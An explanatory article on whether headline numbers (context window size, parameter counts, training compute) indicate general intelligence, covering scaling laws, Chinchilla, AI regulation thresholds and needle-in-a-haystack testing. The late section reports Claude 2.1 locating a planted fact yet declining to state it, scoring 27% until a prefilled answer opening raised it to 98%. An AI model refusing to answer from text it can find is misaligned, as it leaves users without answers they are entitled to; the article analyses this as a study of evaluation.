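# Context window size and other headline numbers as evidence of general intelligence

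## What a context window is, and how its size gets read as intelligence

A context window is the most text that a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can take into account at one time. The model produces text piece by piece, continuing whatever is in the window. Developers usually announce a new model with a few headline numbers, such as the size of its context window, its number of parameters (roughly, how big the model is) and its score on a famous test. Readers, investors and some researchers have taken large values of these numbers as signs of general intelligence.

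### Tokens, parameters and the window

Models process text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words, or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken* shows a tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, splitting "tiktoken is great!" into six: "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!". For English prose, OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts a token at about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. Other languages can need many more tokens. IBM's *What is a context window?* cites a sentence whose Telugu translation took over seven times as many tokens as the English, although it had far fewer characters.

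Parameters, also called weights, are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, has 175 billion of them. They hold whatever the model has kept from its training text, and they normally stay fixed once people start using it. The context window holds the text the model is currently working with. Anthropic's *Context windows* likens it to a "working memory", distinct from the training data, and counts the model's own response as part of it. A user's question, the attached documents, the earlier conversation and the answer in progress must all fit in the same window. So the longest document a model can take is a little shorter than its advertised window. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens but caps input at 922,000.

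Context windows are limited because the model calculates, for each token, how relevant the other tokens are to it. In the basic design, doubling the length of the input quadruples the computation, as IBM explains, though engineers have since found ways to reduce it.

Some rules of thumb turn window sizes into something familiar. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, assumes 250 to 500 words to a page and 10 tokens to a line of computer code. With three-quarters of a word per token, that gives:

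| Window (tokens) | English words | Pages | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 6,000 | 12–24 | 800 |
| 200,000 | 150,000 | 300–600 | 20,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 750,000 | 1,500–3,000 | 100,000 |

*The Great Gatsby* is 72,000 tokens long by Anthropic's count. An 8,000-token window holds about a ninth of it, and a 200,000-token window holds more than two copies.

The amount of text in a token varies between tokenizers, which makes context window sizes harder to compare across companies and years. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a million tokens held about 750,000 words on the company's older tokenizer and holds about 555,000 on the current one, roughly a quarter less.

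### Learning from the prompt

The window acquired its link with learning early. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, introduced GPT-3 and tested what they called in-context learning: picking up a task from material in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. To get a translation, for example, a user writes out several English phrases with their French equivalents, adds one more English phrase, and lets the model continue. Brown and colleagues typically gave 10 to 100 such examples, because that was how many fitted into GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens. (That is around 1,500 English words, by the conversion in OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?*.)

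More examples generally helped, and they helped large models more than small ones. Even if a model can pick up a simple task from a window of 1,500 words, it does not follow that it could pick up a profession from one of 750,000. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether GPT-3 was learning new tasks from its examples or recognising tasks from its training. Anything a model does learn this way is lost once the examples leave the window, because its weights do not change.

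Developers have also encouraged generous interpretations of context window size. Anthropic's *100k context windows*, the May 2023 announcement of Claude's increase from 9,000 tokens to 100,000, compared the model with a human reader. The company wrote that an average person needs five hours or more to read 100,000 tokens, and longer to digest them, while Claude could do it in under a minute. Staff also loaded *The Great Gatsby* with one line changed to say that Mr. Carraway worked on machine learning tooling at Anthropic, and Claude spotted the change in 22 seconds. The reading speed is impressive, but this is a weak test of understanding because the model only had to notice one glaring oddity and had very probably seen the novel during training.

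IBM goes further in its explainer, saying that a larger window generally brings more accuracy, fewer made-up facts and more coherent answers. Anthropic is more cautious in its current documentation, where it says that accuracy and recall degrade as the window fills, an effect it calls "context rot".

A model therefore has both a nominal and an effective context length. The nominal length is the window size the developer advertises. The effective length is the longest input at which the model still performs a given task to a stated accuracy. For example, a model with a nominal length of 1,000,000 tokens might answer 95% of questions correctly when the input is 10,000 tokens long, 80% at 60,000 tokens and 50% at 500,000. Its effective length is 60,000 tokens if the required accuracy is 80%, but only 10,000 if it is 95%. Effective length is hard to advertise because it depends on the task and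 the required accuracy. Epoch AI, which uses an 80% threshold, has found large gaps between the two lengths in many models.

### What counts as general intelligence

A general intelligence claim is a statement that a system can learn or do a wide range of unfamiliar tasks, not just the one it was measured on. People who make such claims disagree about what would make them true. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in current use. OpenAI's definition requires systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Another requires the automation of nearly all AI research, and a third requires an economic change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. A system could meet OpenAI's definition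 without meeting the other two.

More evidence does not always settle whether a model is generally intelligent. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment (2026)* describes a 2023 dispute over a research team's report of "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. Both sides largely agreed on what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as AGI.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most useful definition of AGI for thinking about context windows. Drawing on the psychology of human intelligence, it defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten equally weighted abilities. Three of these concern memory. Working memory is the ability to maintain, manipulate and update information in active attention, long-term memory storage is the ability to keep learning new things from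 recent experience, and long-term memory retrieval is the ability to recall stored knowledge fluently and accurately. GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57% overall, with 4 out of 10 for working memory, 4 out of 10 for retrieval and 0 out of 10 for storage.

The phrase "working memory" in product documentation implies more than the size of a context window can show. Psychologists use the term for both holding information and doing something with it, while window size limits how much a model can hold. Even perfect working memory would be only one of the ten abilities in this scheme.

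### Accept, find, use, generalise

Between "this model takes a million tokens" and "this model is generally intelligent" lie four separate steps, and each needs its own evidence:

- Accept: the model takes in N tokens.
- Find: the model retrieves a particular fact from those tokens.
- Use: the model reasons with what it retrieves, combining parts of the text to reach an answer that no single passage states.
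- Generalise: the model does well at many kinds of unfamiliar work.

A model can pass one step and fail the next. Suppose a manufacturer wants to question a model about a 700-page supply contract. By Epoch AI's rules of thumb, the contract is between 233,000 and 467,000 tokens long, so a model with a million-token window can accept it but one with a 200,000-token window can't. Here "accept" means only that the whole contract fits in the window. Even this step can mislead, because some chat products drop the oldest text as new text arrives. A user might then get a fluent answer from a model that no longer has the opening chapters.

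The manufacturer asks what the contract's penalty is for late delivery. The model correctly answers 2% of the order's value per week, as stated on page 212. Researchers often check this ability to find information with a needle-in-a-haystack test, in which they hide one sentence in a long text and ask the model to retrieve it.

Now suppose the model is asked what the supplier owes on a $400,000 order that was signed in April and arrived five weeks late. Five weeks at 2% is 10%, or $40,000, but page 388 caps penalties at 6% of the order, or $24,000. An amendment on page 655 raises the cap to 8% for any order signed after 1 March, so the right answer is $32,000. A model that stops at page 212 would pass the earlier test but get this sum wrong, even if it quoted the contract accurately. So would a model that stops at page 388, where the outdated cap is a distractor, meaning text that resembles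 the answer but is wrong.

Suppose a third model gets $32,000 and handles a hundred other contracts just as well. A claim that it is generally intelligent is about what would happen if the manufacturer then asked it to find out why a machine on the factory floor keeps jamming, or taught it a card game somebody made up that morning. Skill with contracts is some evidence for that claim, since careful reasoning over documents carries over to a good deal of office work, but it is weak evidence that the model could diagnose the jammed machine. The card game also shows that a capable system doesn't have to take the steps in order. The rules fit on one page, so a model with an 8,000-token window might play it better than a model with a million-token window.

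### What makes a number a good proxy

Nobody can measure intelligence directly, so people measure something else as a proxy. Psychologists who faced this problem with personality tests developed the concept of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applied this concept to 445 published benchmarks (standard tests) for language models. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid in this sense, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

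If a number is a good proxy for a quality, ranking models by it should give roughly the same order as other good measures of that quality. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. Rankings from tests of the same ability should agree more than rankings from tests of different abilities, but for capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, the agreement was often just as strong across abilities as within them. Rankings on one widely reported test of social bias were closer to those on the reasoning tests than to those on other tests of bias.

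The broad agreement among capability tests may partly reflect some underlying general ability. But Desai and colleagues found that a shared design, such as the same scoring format, sometimes tied benchmarks together more closely than a shared subject did.

Those benchmarks at least score models on a task, whereas window size is a specification, like the capacity of a fuel tank. If it correlates with ability at all, that is because developers who can afford long windows can also afford better training.

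A good proxy must also keep tracking the quality it stands for once developers optimize for it. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, quote the familiar form of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Why machines will still not rule the world (2026)* traces the idea to the economist Charles Goodhart, who noticed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once officials used them for control. The paper argues that benchmarks fail in the same way when developers train on the questions or publish only their flattering results.

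*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI (2020)* describes four kinds of failure under Goodhart's law, drawn from earlier work by Manheim and Garrabrant. The one they call causal fits context windows best. A proxy and a goal may move together without either causing the other, and then raising the proxy can leave the goal unchanged. Holding a match under a thermometer raises the reading without warming the room. Similarly, a developer that lengthens a model's context window and changes nothing else raises the number without improving the model's reasoning.

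By the end of 2023, AI companies were competing on window size. The programmer Willison (2023) wrote on his blog that Claude, with its 100,000-token window, had lost "one of its key differentiators" when OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo with a 128,000-token window. Anthropic responded about two weeks later with a 200,000-token window.

### Advertised windows, 2020 to 2026

The sizes below are nominal. GPT-3's size comes from Brown and colleagues, and the sizes for the first ChatGPT model and the standard GPT-4 come from IBM. The size for the larger version of GPT-4 comes from SiliconANGLE (2023). The figures for November 2023 come from Willison, those for 2024 and 2025 from Epoch AI, and the rest from the developers' pages, including Anthropic's *Models overview*.

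| Date | Model | Advertised window (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | 2,048 |
| Late 2022 | GPT-3.5, in the first ChatGPT | 4,096 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 8,192 (larger version: 32,768) |
| May 2023 | Claude | 100,000 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 128,000 |
| November 2023 | Claude 2.1 | 200,000 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2,000,000 (first announced at 1,000,000) |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout | 10,000,000 |
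| April 2025 | GPT-4.1 | 1,000,000 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 1,050,000 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | 1,000,000 each |

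## Parameter counts, the headline number before context length

Before developers competed on context windows, they competed on parameter counts. From 2019 to about 2022, headlines about new language models usually gave the parameter count, and readers took a larger count to mean a smarter model, which the evidence supported for a while.

### From GPT-2 to Wu Dao 2.0

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. It had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor, and was trained on more than ten times as much text. The company reported that the model could do some reading comprehension, translation, summarisation and question answering without being trained specifically for those tasks. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) compared four sizes of the model and found that scores generally rose with size. OpenAI released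 the smallest version first and held back the largest until November, citing the risk of misuse, so parameter count was already being used as a rough measure of danger as well as ability.

GPT-3 followed in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, about 117 times as many as GPT-2. Brown and colleagues trained eight sizes of the model on the same amount of text, so their comparison isolates the effect of size better than most. The second-largest, with 13 billion parameters, got about half of two-digit additions right, while the largest got all of them right.

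Later announcements emphasized parameter counts more. In June 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence presented Wu Dao 2.0, which worked with both text and images and had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. The academy's chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, said that the way to artificial general intelligence was through big models and big computing power. That October Microsoft and Nvidia announced Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters, as the largest and most powerful model of its type, citing leading scores on reading comprehension, commonsense reasoning and several other language tests. The phrase "of its type" excluded models like Wu Dao 2.0, which use only a fraction of their parameters at a time.

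### The scaling laws

The best reason to trust parameter counts came from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained many models of different sizes and measured each one's loss, which is lower the more probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next in a text.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that a language model's loss falls as a power law in its number of parameters, N. When the model has plenty of training text, loss is proportional to N^−0.076, so each tenfold increase in parameters cuts loss by about 16%, whether from one million to ten million or from one billion to ten billion. Loss followed similar laws for the amount of training text and the amount of computation.

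The 16% improvement from each tenfold increase in size compounds. By this formula, the 117-fold increase in parameters from GPT-2 to GPT-3 should cut the loss by about 30%. A model that had typically given the correct next token a probability of 10% would then give it about 20%. Because the law held over a wide range of sizes, a lab could also estimate what a larger model would achieve before paying to train it.

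Headlines about parameter counts left out two qualifications. First, loss measures how well a model predicts text, and the formula relating loss to model size doesn't predict which abilities a lower loss will bring. GPT-3's addition scores, for example, jumped between the two largest sizes, while the loss curve was smooth. Second, the formula assumes that training text is not in short supply.

A developer has a fixed budget of computation to divide between a bigger model and more text. Training an ordinary model takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any extra budget should go into size. By their formula, ten times the computation should go with a model about 5.4 times larger and only about 1.9 times as much text. Developers followed this approach, and *Scaling laws as governance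 clocks*, an essay on using such laws in AI policy, describes the result as a "parameter-heavy, data-light" era and puts GPT-3 at roughly 1.7 training tokens per parameter.

### Chinchilla

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind revisited the question in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and found that the two should grow in proportion. With ten times the computation, a developer should make the model about 3.2 times larger and train it on about 3.2 times as much text. For the largest models of the day, this came to around 20 training tokens per parameter.

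By that standard, the famous models were much too big for their training data. DeepMind's own Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, or about 1.1 tokens per parameter. To test their result, the team trained Chinchilla with roughly the same amount of computation as Gopher, but gave it 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. The table's model sizes and token counts come from Hoffmann and colleagues, and its computation figures come from the 6 × N × D rule.

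| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10^23 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1,400 billion | 20 | 5.9 × 10^23 |

Chinchilla, at a quarter of Gopher's size, beat it on almost everything:

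| Test | Gopher (%) | Chinchilla (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 60.0 | 67.6 |
| Average of 62 varied tasks (BIG-bench) | 54.4 | 65.1 |
| High-school reading comprehension (RACE-h) | 71.6 | 82.3 |
| Factual questions answered from memory (Natural Questions) | 28.2 | 35.5 |
| Predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 74.5 | 77.4 |

Gopher beat Chinchilla in only four of the 57 exam subjects and four of the 62 varied tasks. Megatron-Turing NLG has more than seven times Chinchilla's parameters and used about one and a half times as much computation in training, but it scored 76.6% at predicting the last word of a passage, slightly below Chinchilla.

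Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with the earlier team to how that team had scheduled its training runs. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced both results and traced the gap to other details, such as how each team had counted computation and tuned the smaller models. Their corrected results agreed with those of Hoffmann and colleagues.

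Even after Chinchilla, the larger of two models with the same design and the same high ratio of training tokens to parameters should predict text better. But readers could no longer tell which of two models was stronger from parameter counts without token counts, and developers soon raised the ratio of tokens to parameters even further. Meta trained the smallest of its first Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens for 8 billion parameters, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. A small model is cheaper to run, so the savings can make up for the extra spending on training.

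### The 100-trillion-parameter rumour

The most widely repeated parameter count of the period was 100 trillion, for a version of GPT-4 that never existed. In August 2021 Andrew Feldman, chief executive of the chip company Cerebras, told *Wired* that, from talking to OpenAI, he understood GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters and would take several years. The next month the writer Alberto Romero put the figure in the headline of a widely shared article and pointed out that the human brain has around 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. The comparison made a second-hand remark about hardware read like a forecast of human-level AI.

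After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the rumored parameter count for GPT-4 spread again on social media, this time in a picture of a small dot for GPT-3 beside an enormous circle for GPT-4. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the picture "complete bullshit" in a January 2023 interview and said people expecting so much of GPT-4 were "begging to be disappointed".

Readers of Hoffmann and colleagues could have checked the rumour with simple arithmetic. At their ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter, an ordinary model with 100 trillion parameters would need 2,000 trillion tokens, more than 1,400 times as many as Chinchilla had, and about two million times Chinchilla's computation.

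OpenAI's GPT-4 Technical Report, released in March 2023, withheld the model's size, training computation and data, citing competition and safety. A month later Altman compared the interest in parameter counts to chip makers' race in the 1990s and 2000s to advertise the most gigahertz.

### What the count leaves out in 2026

People still guess at parameter counts that companies keep secret. On 30 August 2026, four days before OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, Internet Info Agency's *OpenAI's Next-Gen AI Model Astra Enters New Testing Phase* (2026) carried an estimate of 10 trillion parameters. AI2SQL's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, an article by a software vendor, traces that figure to leak accounts on X and finds it nowhere in OpenAI's own material. Such accounts also claimed a context window of 1.5 million tokens, well above the size OpenAI documents. Parameter count is also still presented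 as a measure of intelligence. Overchat, a company that sells access to chatbots, told readers curious about GPT-6 that "a larger number of parameters essentially means a smarter model", though it called this an oversimplification.

Some developers still publish parameter counts. The French company Mistral describes its Large 4 as a 1-trillion-parameter model, and in October 2026 released the weights for anyone to download. But only about 49 billion of those parameters are active at a time, according to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*.

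The total and active counts differ because of a design called mixture of experts. The developer divides much of the model into many sub-networks, the "experts", and a small routing component picks a few of them to process each token. The total count affects how much the model can store and how much computer memory it needs, while the active count largely determines how much computation each token requires. Large 4 uses about 5% of its parameters per token. Its predecessor, Large 3, had 41 billion active out of 675 billion, according to Mistral (2025). Between the two models, the headline total grew by 48% and the active count by about 20%.

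Wu Dao 2.0's 1.75 trillion parameters were never comparable with GPT-3's 175 billion, because Wu Dao 2.0 was a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, while GPT-3 used all of them. Even if the GPT-6 Astra rumour were true, it would leave out how many parameters are active for each token.

A model's performance can change a lot while its parameter count stays the same. Mistral's Large 4 had 1 trillion parameters both at its public preview in early October and when Mistral released its weights about three weeks later. In between, Mistral continued the model's reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards good attempts. Large 4's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding work in a command-line terminal, rose from 28% to 41%, the highest of any model with downloadable weights.

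### From parameters to computation in law

Lawmakers also wanted a single number that would pick out the most capable models. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, still uses the parameter count. One of its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs that open the law) treats a model as displaying "significant generality" if it has at least a billion parameters, as the largest version of GPT-2 did, and was trained on a large amount of data.

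For the strictest duties, though, the Act relies on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. If a general-purpose model takes more than 10^25 operations, regulators presume that it poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. Its provider must notify the European Commission, test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk based on other evidence, including its parameter count, benchmark results and number of users.

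*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) describes a US federal export framework with a threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times higher. The Trump administration withdrew the framework in May 2025, but states adopted the same figure. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26, and Illinois has a law on frontier models too, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

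An ordinary model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, as Chinchilla was, would reach 10^25 operations at about 290 billion parameters and 10^26 at about 910 billion. Chinchilla used less than a sixteenth of the EU's figure.

Regulators chose computation for several reasons. The Commission's 2025 guidelines for general-purpose models note that it combines the number of parameters and the number of training examples into one figure. This addresses the problem Chinchilla exposed, because a large model trained on little text and a small model trained on a lot of text can now be compared on one scale. The Act's recitals call computation one of the relevant approximations of capability and add that developers allocate it far in advance, so a company can know before training ends whether its model will exceed the threshold. A capability test would be more direct, but it needs a model to test, and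 strong models soon score near the maximum.

Researchers made a similar case in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). The paper notes that developers were getting more capable models from larger training runs, and that many of the new abilities, such as automated hacking, can do harm as well as good. It supports using a compute threshold to pick out models for closer scrutiny, provided regulators update it and add other measures. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of academics wrote at the governor's request, reached much the same conclusion. It found compute the most attractive of the cost-based thresholds but said it worked best in combination with others.

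SB 53 combines compute with revenue, since its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But the compute threshold also acts as a floor. According to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, legislators excluded models below the threshold to meet opponents' objections. They were therefore relying on it to leave out only models that mattered less.

A fixed threshold for training compute can catch too many models, because computation gets cheaper and very large training runs become common. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, which considers training compute a useful proxy for capability, similarly concluded from its own projections that regulators would have to cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold.

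A fixed line can also miss strong models. Jared Kaplan, lead author of the 2020 scaling laws paper, is now chief science officer of Anthropic. In December 2026 he disclosed, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that had pushed the frontier forward. Better algorithms had contributed more than extra computation to the recent growth in ability. Even a very capable Claude model is not a frontier model under California's definition if it falls below that line, though Anthropic would still have duties as a company if any of its models crossed it. The EU's lower line probably catches more of them.

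In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure bad news for proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. If a much smaller cluster can train a dangerous model, inspectors may be monitoring the wrong sites. The post added that, according to a clarification on X, the figure includes reinforcement learning, which rules out the easiest way to explain it away. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's very largest models to have used more than 10^26. Both can be right, because the strongest model may have used more than 10^26 while models close behind it used less. An agreement meant to contain dangerous abilities has to cover those slightly weaker models too.

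Computation still matters. Kaplan describes it as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Much of a lab's computation goes into experiments and serving customers. A threshold on the computation used to train one model does not count the experiments that made the training efficient.

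Kaplan's article responded to a proposal from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that labs agree on limits based on pretraining loss, along with other measurements, and commit not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and its loss is the quantity that the 2020 scaling laws described. Measuring it directly avoids guessing it from size or computation. Kaplan agreed that loss is an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own figures, but warned that it has drawbacks as a basis for limits. It does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn, among other things, to write code and solve science problems. Mistral's 13-point gain on Terminal-Bench came from that stage, so it would not have counted toward a limit on pretraining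 loss.

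## Claude's 200,000-token window and the needle-in-a-haystack test

In May 2023, while OpenAI was keeping GPT-4's parameter count secret, Anthropic advertised a 100,000-token context window for Claude. It told businesses they could put a whole book into the prompt and ask questions that required a synthesis of many parts of it. They could also have Claude weigh the pros and cons of a piece of legislation or identify a company's strategic risks from its annual reports. For complex questions, Anthropic expected this to work substantially better than vector search, which splits documents into passages and gives the model only those closest in meaning to the question. The *Great Gatsby* demonstration had not tested whether Claude could use a long text in these ways.

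Anthropic already knew that results depended on how a user asked. In September it published *Prompt engineering for Claude's long context window* (2023), a study of two ways to improve Claude's recall: having the model pull out relevant quotations before answering, and giving it examples of correctly answered questions about other parts of the document.

On 21 November 2023 Anthropic doubled Claude's context window to 200,000 tokens. It said in *Introducing Claude 2.1* (2023) that users could now upload an entire codebase, the *Iliad*, or an S-1, the long filing a US company makes before selling shares to the public, and that Claude could summarise such material, answer questions about it, forecast trends and compare documents. Anthropic also reported that Claude 2.1 made half as many false statements as Claude 2.0 and was much more likely to admit uncertainty than to give a wrong answer.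 This caution soon affected how well the new window appeared to work.

### Kamradt's test

In July 2023 Nelson Liu and colleagues at Stanford, Berkeley and Samaya AI reported an effect they called "Lost in the Middle". Language models retrieved information well from the beginning and end of a document but tended to overlook the middle, and more so as the input grew. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4 Turbo's best new feature doesn't work very well*, this work inspired several developers to test GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's new model with a 128,000-token window.

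One of them was Greg Kamradt, whose test became the standard one. Kamradt (2023), in *Needle In A Haystack*, published the code. The test works as follows:

1. Take essays by the investor Paul Graham, mostly about startups, and cut them to a chosen length, say 100,000 tokens. This is the haystack.
2. Insert the needle at a chosen depth, where 0% is the top of the text and 100% the bottom. Kamradt's needle was a sentence recommending a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day as the best thing to do in San Francisco.
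3. Give the model the whole text and ask, "What is the most fun thing to do in San Francisco?"
4. Have a separate copy of GPT-4 grade the answer. As Inspect Evals' *Needle in a Haystack (NIAH)* sets out, the possible scores are 1 (unrelated to the right answer), 3, 5, 7 and 10 (completely accurate).
5. Repeat for every combination of length and depth.

The result is a heat map with a column for each length and a row for each depth, in which the colour of each cell shows the score. According to Kamradt's slides, *LLM Context Length Testing*, he used 15 lengths and 15 depths for GPT-4 Turbo, or 225 cells. For Claude 2.1, which he tested on the day of its release, he used 35 of each, or 1,225 cells, with the depths bunched towards the top and bottom of the document.

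GPT-4 Turbo found the needle almost every time up to about 73,000 tokens. Beyond that it began to miss needles placed between 10% and 50% of the way down the document, though it still found those at the very top at any length. Kamradt tested the longer lengths twice, and most of the imperfect cells on his slide show 65% or 55%. On his scale, two runs can average 65% only if they scored 10 and 3, and 55% only if they scored 10 and 1, so at many positions GPT-4 Turbo gave a perfect answer on one try and a poor one on the other.

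Claude 2.1 did much worse, scoring 27% overall. It almost always found facts at the very top or bottom of the document. Elsewhere its accuracy began to slip at about 24,000 tokens and fell sharply above 90,000, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's best Claude 2.1 feature suffers the same fate as GPT-4 Turbo*. The article recommended giving the model 8,000 to 16,000 tokens at a time for reliable answers.

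Claude 2.1 had a larger nominal window than GPT-4 Turbo but a shorter effective one on this test. GPT-4 Turbo started to fail a little over halfway through its window, and Claude 2.1 about an eighth of the way through. Both results come from one needle in one haystack, and The Decoder noted that the early tests of GPT-4 Turbo were too small to be statistically significant.

### Anthropic's reply

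Anthropic responded on 6 December with *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1*. It did not dispute the scores, but argued that Claude 2.1 could find the sentence and was reluctant to rely on it. The model usually failed by replying that the essays gave no definitive answer about San Francisco. Anthropic had trained it to avoid claims that a document doesn't support, and one line about a sandwich among essays on startups looks like poor support.

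Staff reproduced the behaviour with a US government spending bill. They inserted a line declaring 23 May "National Needle Hunting Day" and asked about it. Claude noticed the line but would not confirm that the holiday was real. They also asked about a sentence from one of Graham's own essays, on what he did a few hours before the announcement that Yahoo was buying his company, Viaweb. With Kamradt's original prompt, Claude answered correctly wherever they put the essay in the window.

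Anthropic staff raised Claude 2.1's score on the original test from 27% to 98% by starting the model's answer with "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:". Anthropic's interface lets a developer write the opening words of an answer, and the model continues from there. After this opening, a quotation is a more natural continuation than a refusal.

Dhinakaran and Jolley (2024), two staff members at Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI systems, had less success with the same added sentence. In *The Needle In a Haystack Test*, they used a random number as the needle and had a program check whether it appeared in the answer. They reported that the added sentence cut Claude 2.1's misses from 165 to 74, but they could not reproduce the 98%.

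By March 2024 Anthropic had built the added sentence into its own version of the test. It also drew at random on 30 different needles and added a second haystack of Wikipedia articles and legal, financial and medical documents. Anthropic's *Model Card Claude 3* gives Claude 2.1's score on this version. One model had now received quite different results:

| Test of Claude 2.1 | Score |
|---|---|
| Kamradt's test, original prompt | 27% |
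| Kamradt's test, with the added sentence | 98% |
| Viaweb question, with the added sentence | 90–95% |
| Anthropic's revised test, with the added sentence | 94.5% |

### What a score means if one sentence can move it

Claude 2.1 had the same weights, window and essays in the run that scored 27% and the run that scored 98%, so it must have been able to locate the needle in most of the cases it had failed. Most of the gap therefore had nothing to do with memory. A needle score depends on the prompt as well as the model, and Kamradt's comparison of Claude with GPT-4 Turbo partly measured how readily each model repeated an odd claim.

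Reluctance probably isn't the whole explanation, though. The sandwich sentence is just as out of place in 1,000 tokens of startup essays as in 150,000, yet Claude 2.1 had trouble mainly with the longer texts. Anthropic suggested that the reluctance is stronger in longer contexts, which would explain this, but so would a model that reads long texts less reliably. Arize's 74 remaining misses also suggest that something besides reluctance was involved. Anthropic's account doesn't fully explain the Viaweb question either. If Claude answered it correctly at every position with the original prompt, the 90–95% it scored with the added sentence looks like a slight decline.

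The added sentence that raised the score from 27% to 98% implies that the document contains an answer, which a real user often doesn't know, so the 27% can't be dismissed as a testing mistake. If a lawyer asks whether a 500-page contract lets the supplier subcontract the work, and the contract never mentions it, the right answer is that the contract doesn't say. A reply that must open with "the most relevant sentence" is likely to quote something anyway. Kamradt's test has no questions of this kind, so it doesn't penalize a model that always quotes something. Dhinakaran and Jolley saw the problem and ran a separate check on cases where the answer was missing.

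Both scores were informative for someone choosing a product in late 2023. The 98% showed what a developer who knew the trick could get out of the window, and the 27% showed what an ordinary user might get when asking about an isolated, surprising fact. The announcement included neither score, only the 200,000-token window size.

### What the test leaves out

Even a perfect score is evidence for very little of what Anthropic had promised. Kamradt's question and his needle share the words "thing to do in San Francisco", so a simple text search would find the answer. The surrounding essays are about other things, so few sentences could be mistaken for it. The answer is a single sentence, which the model only has to repeat.

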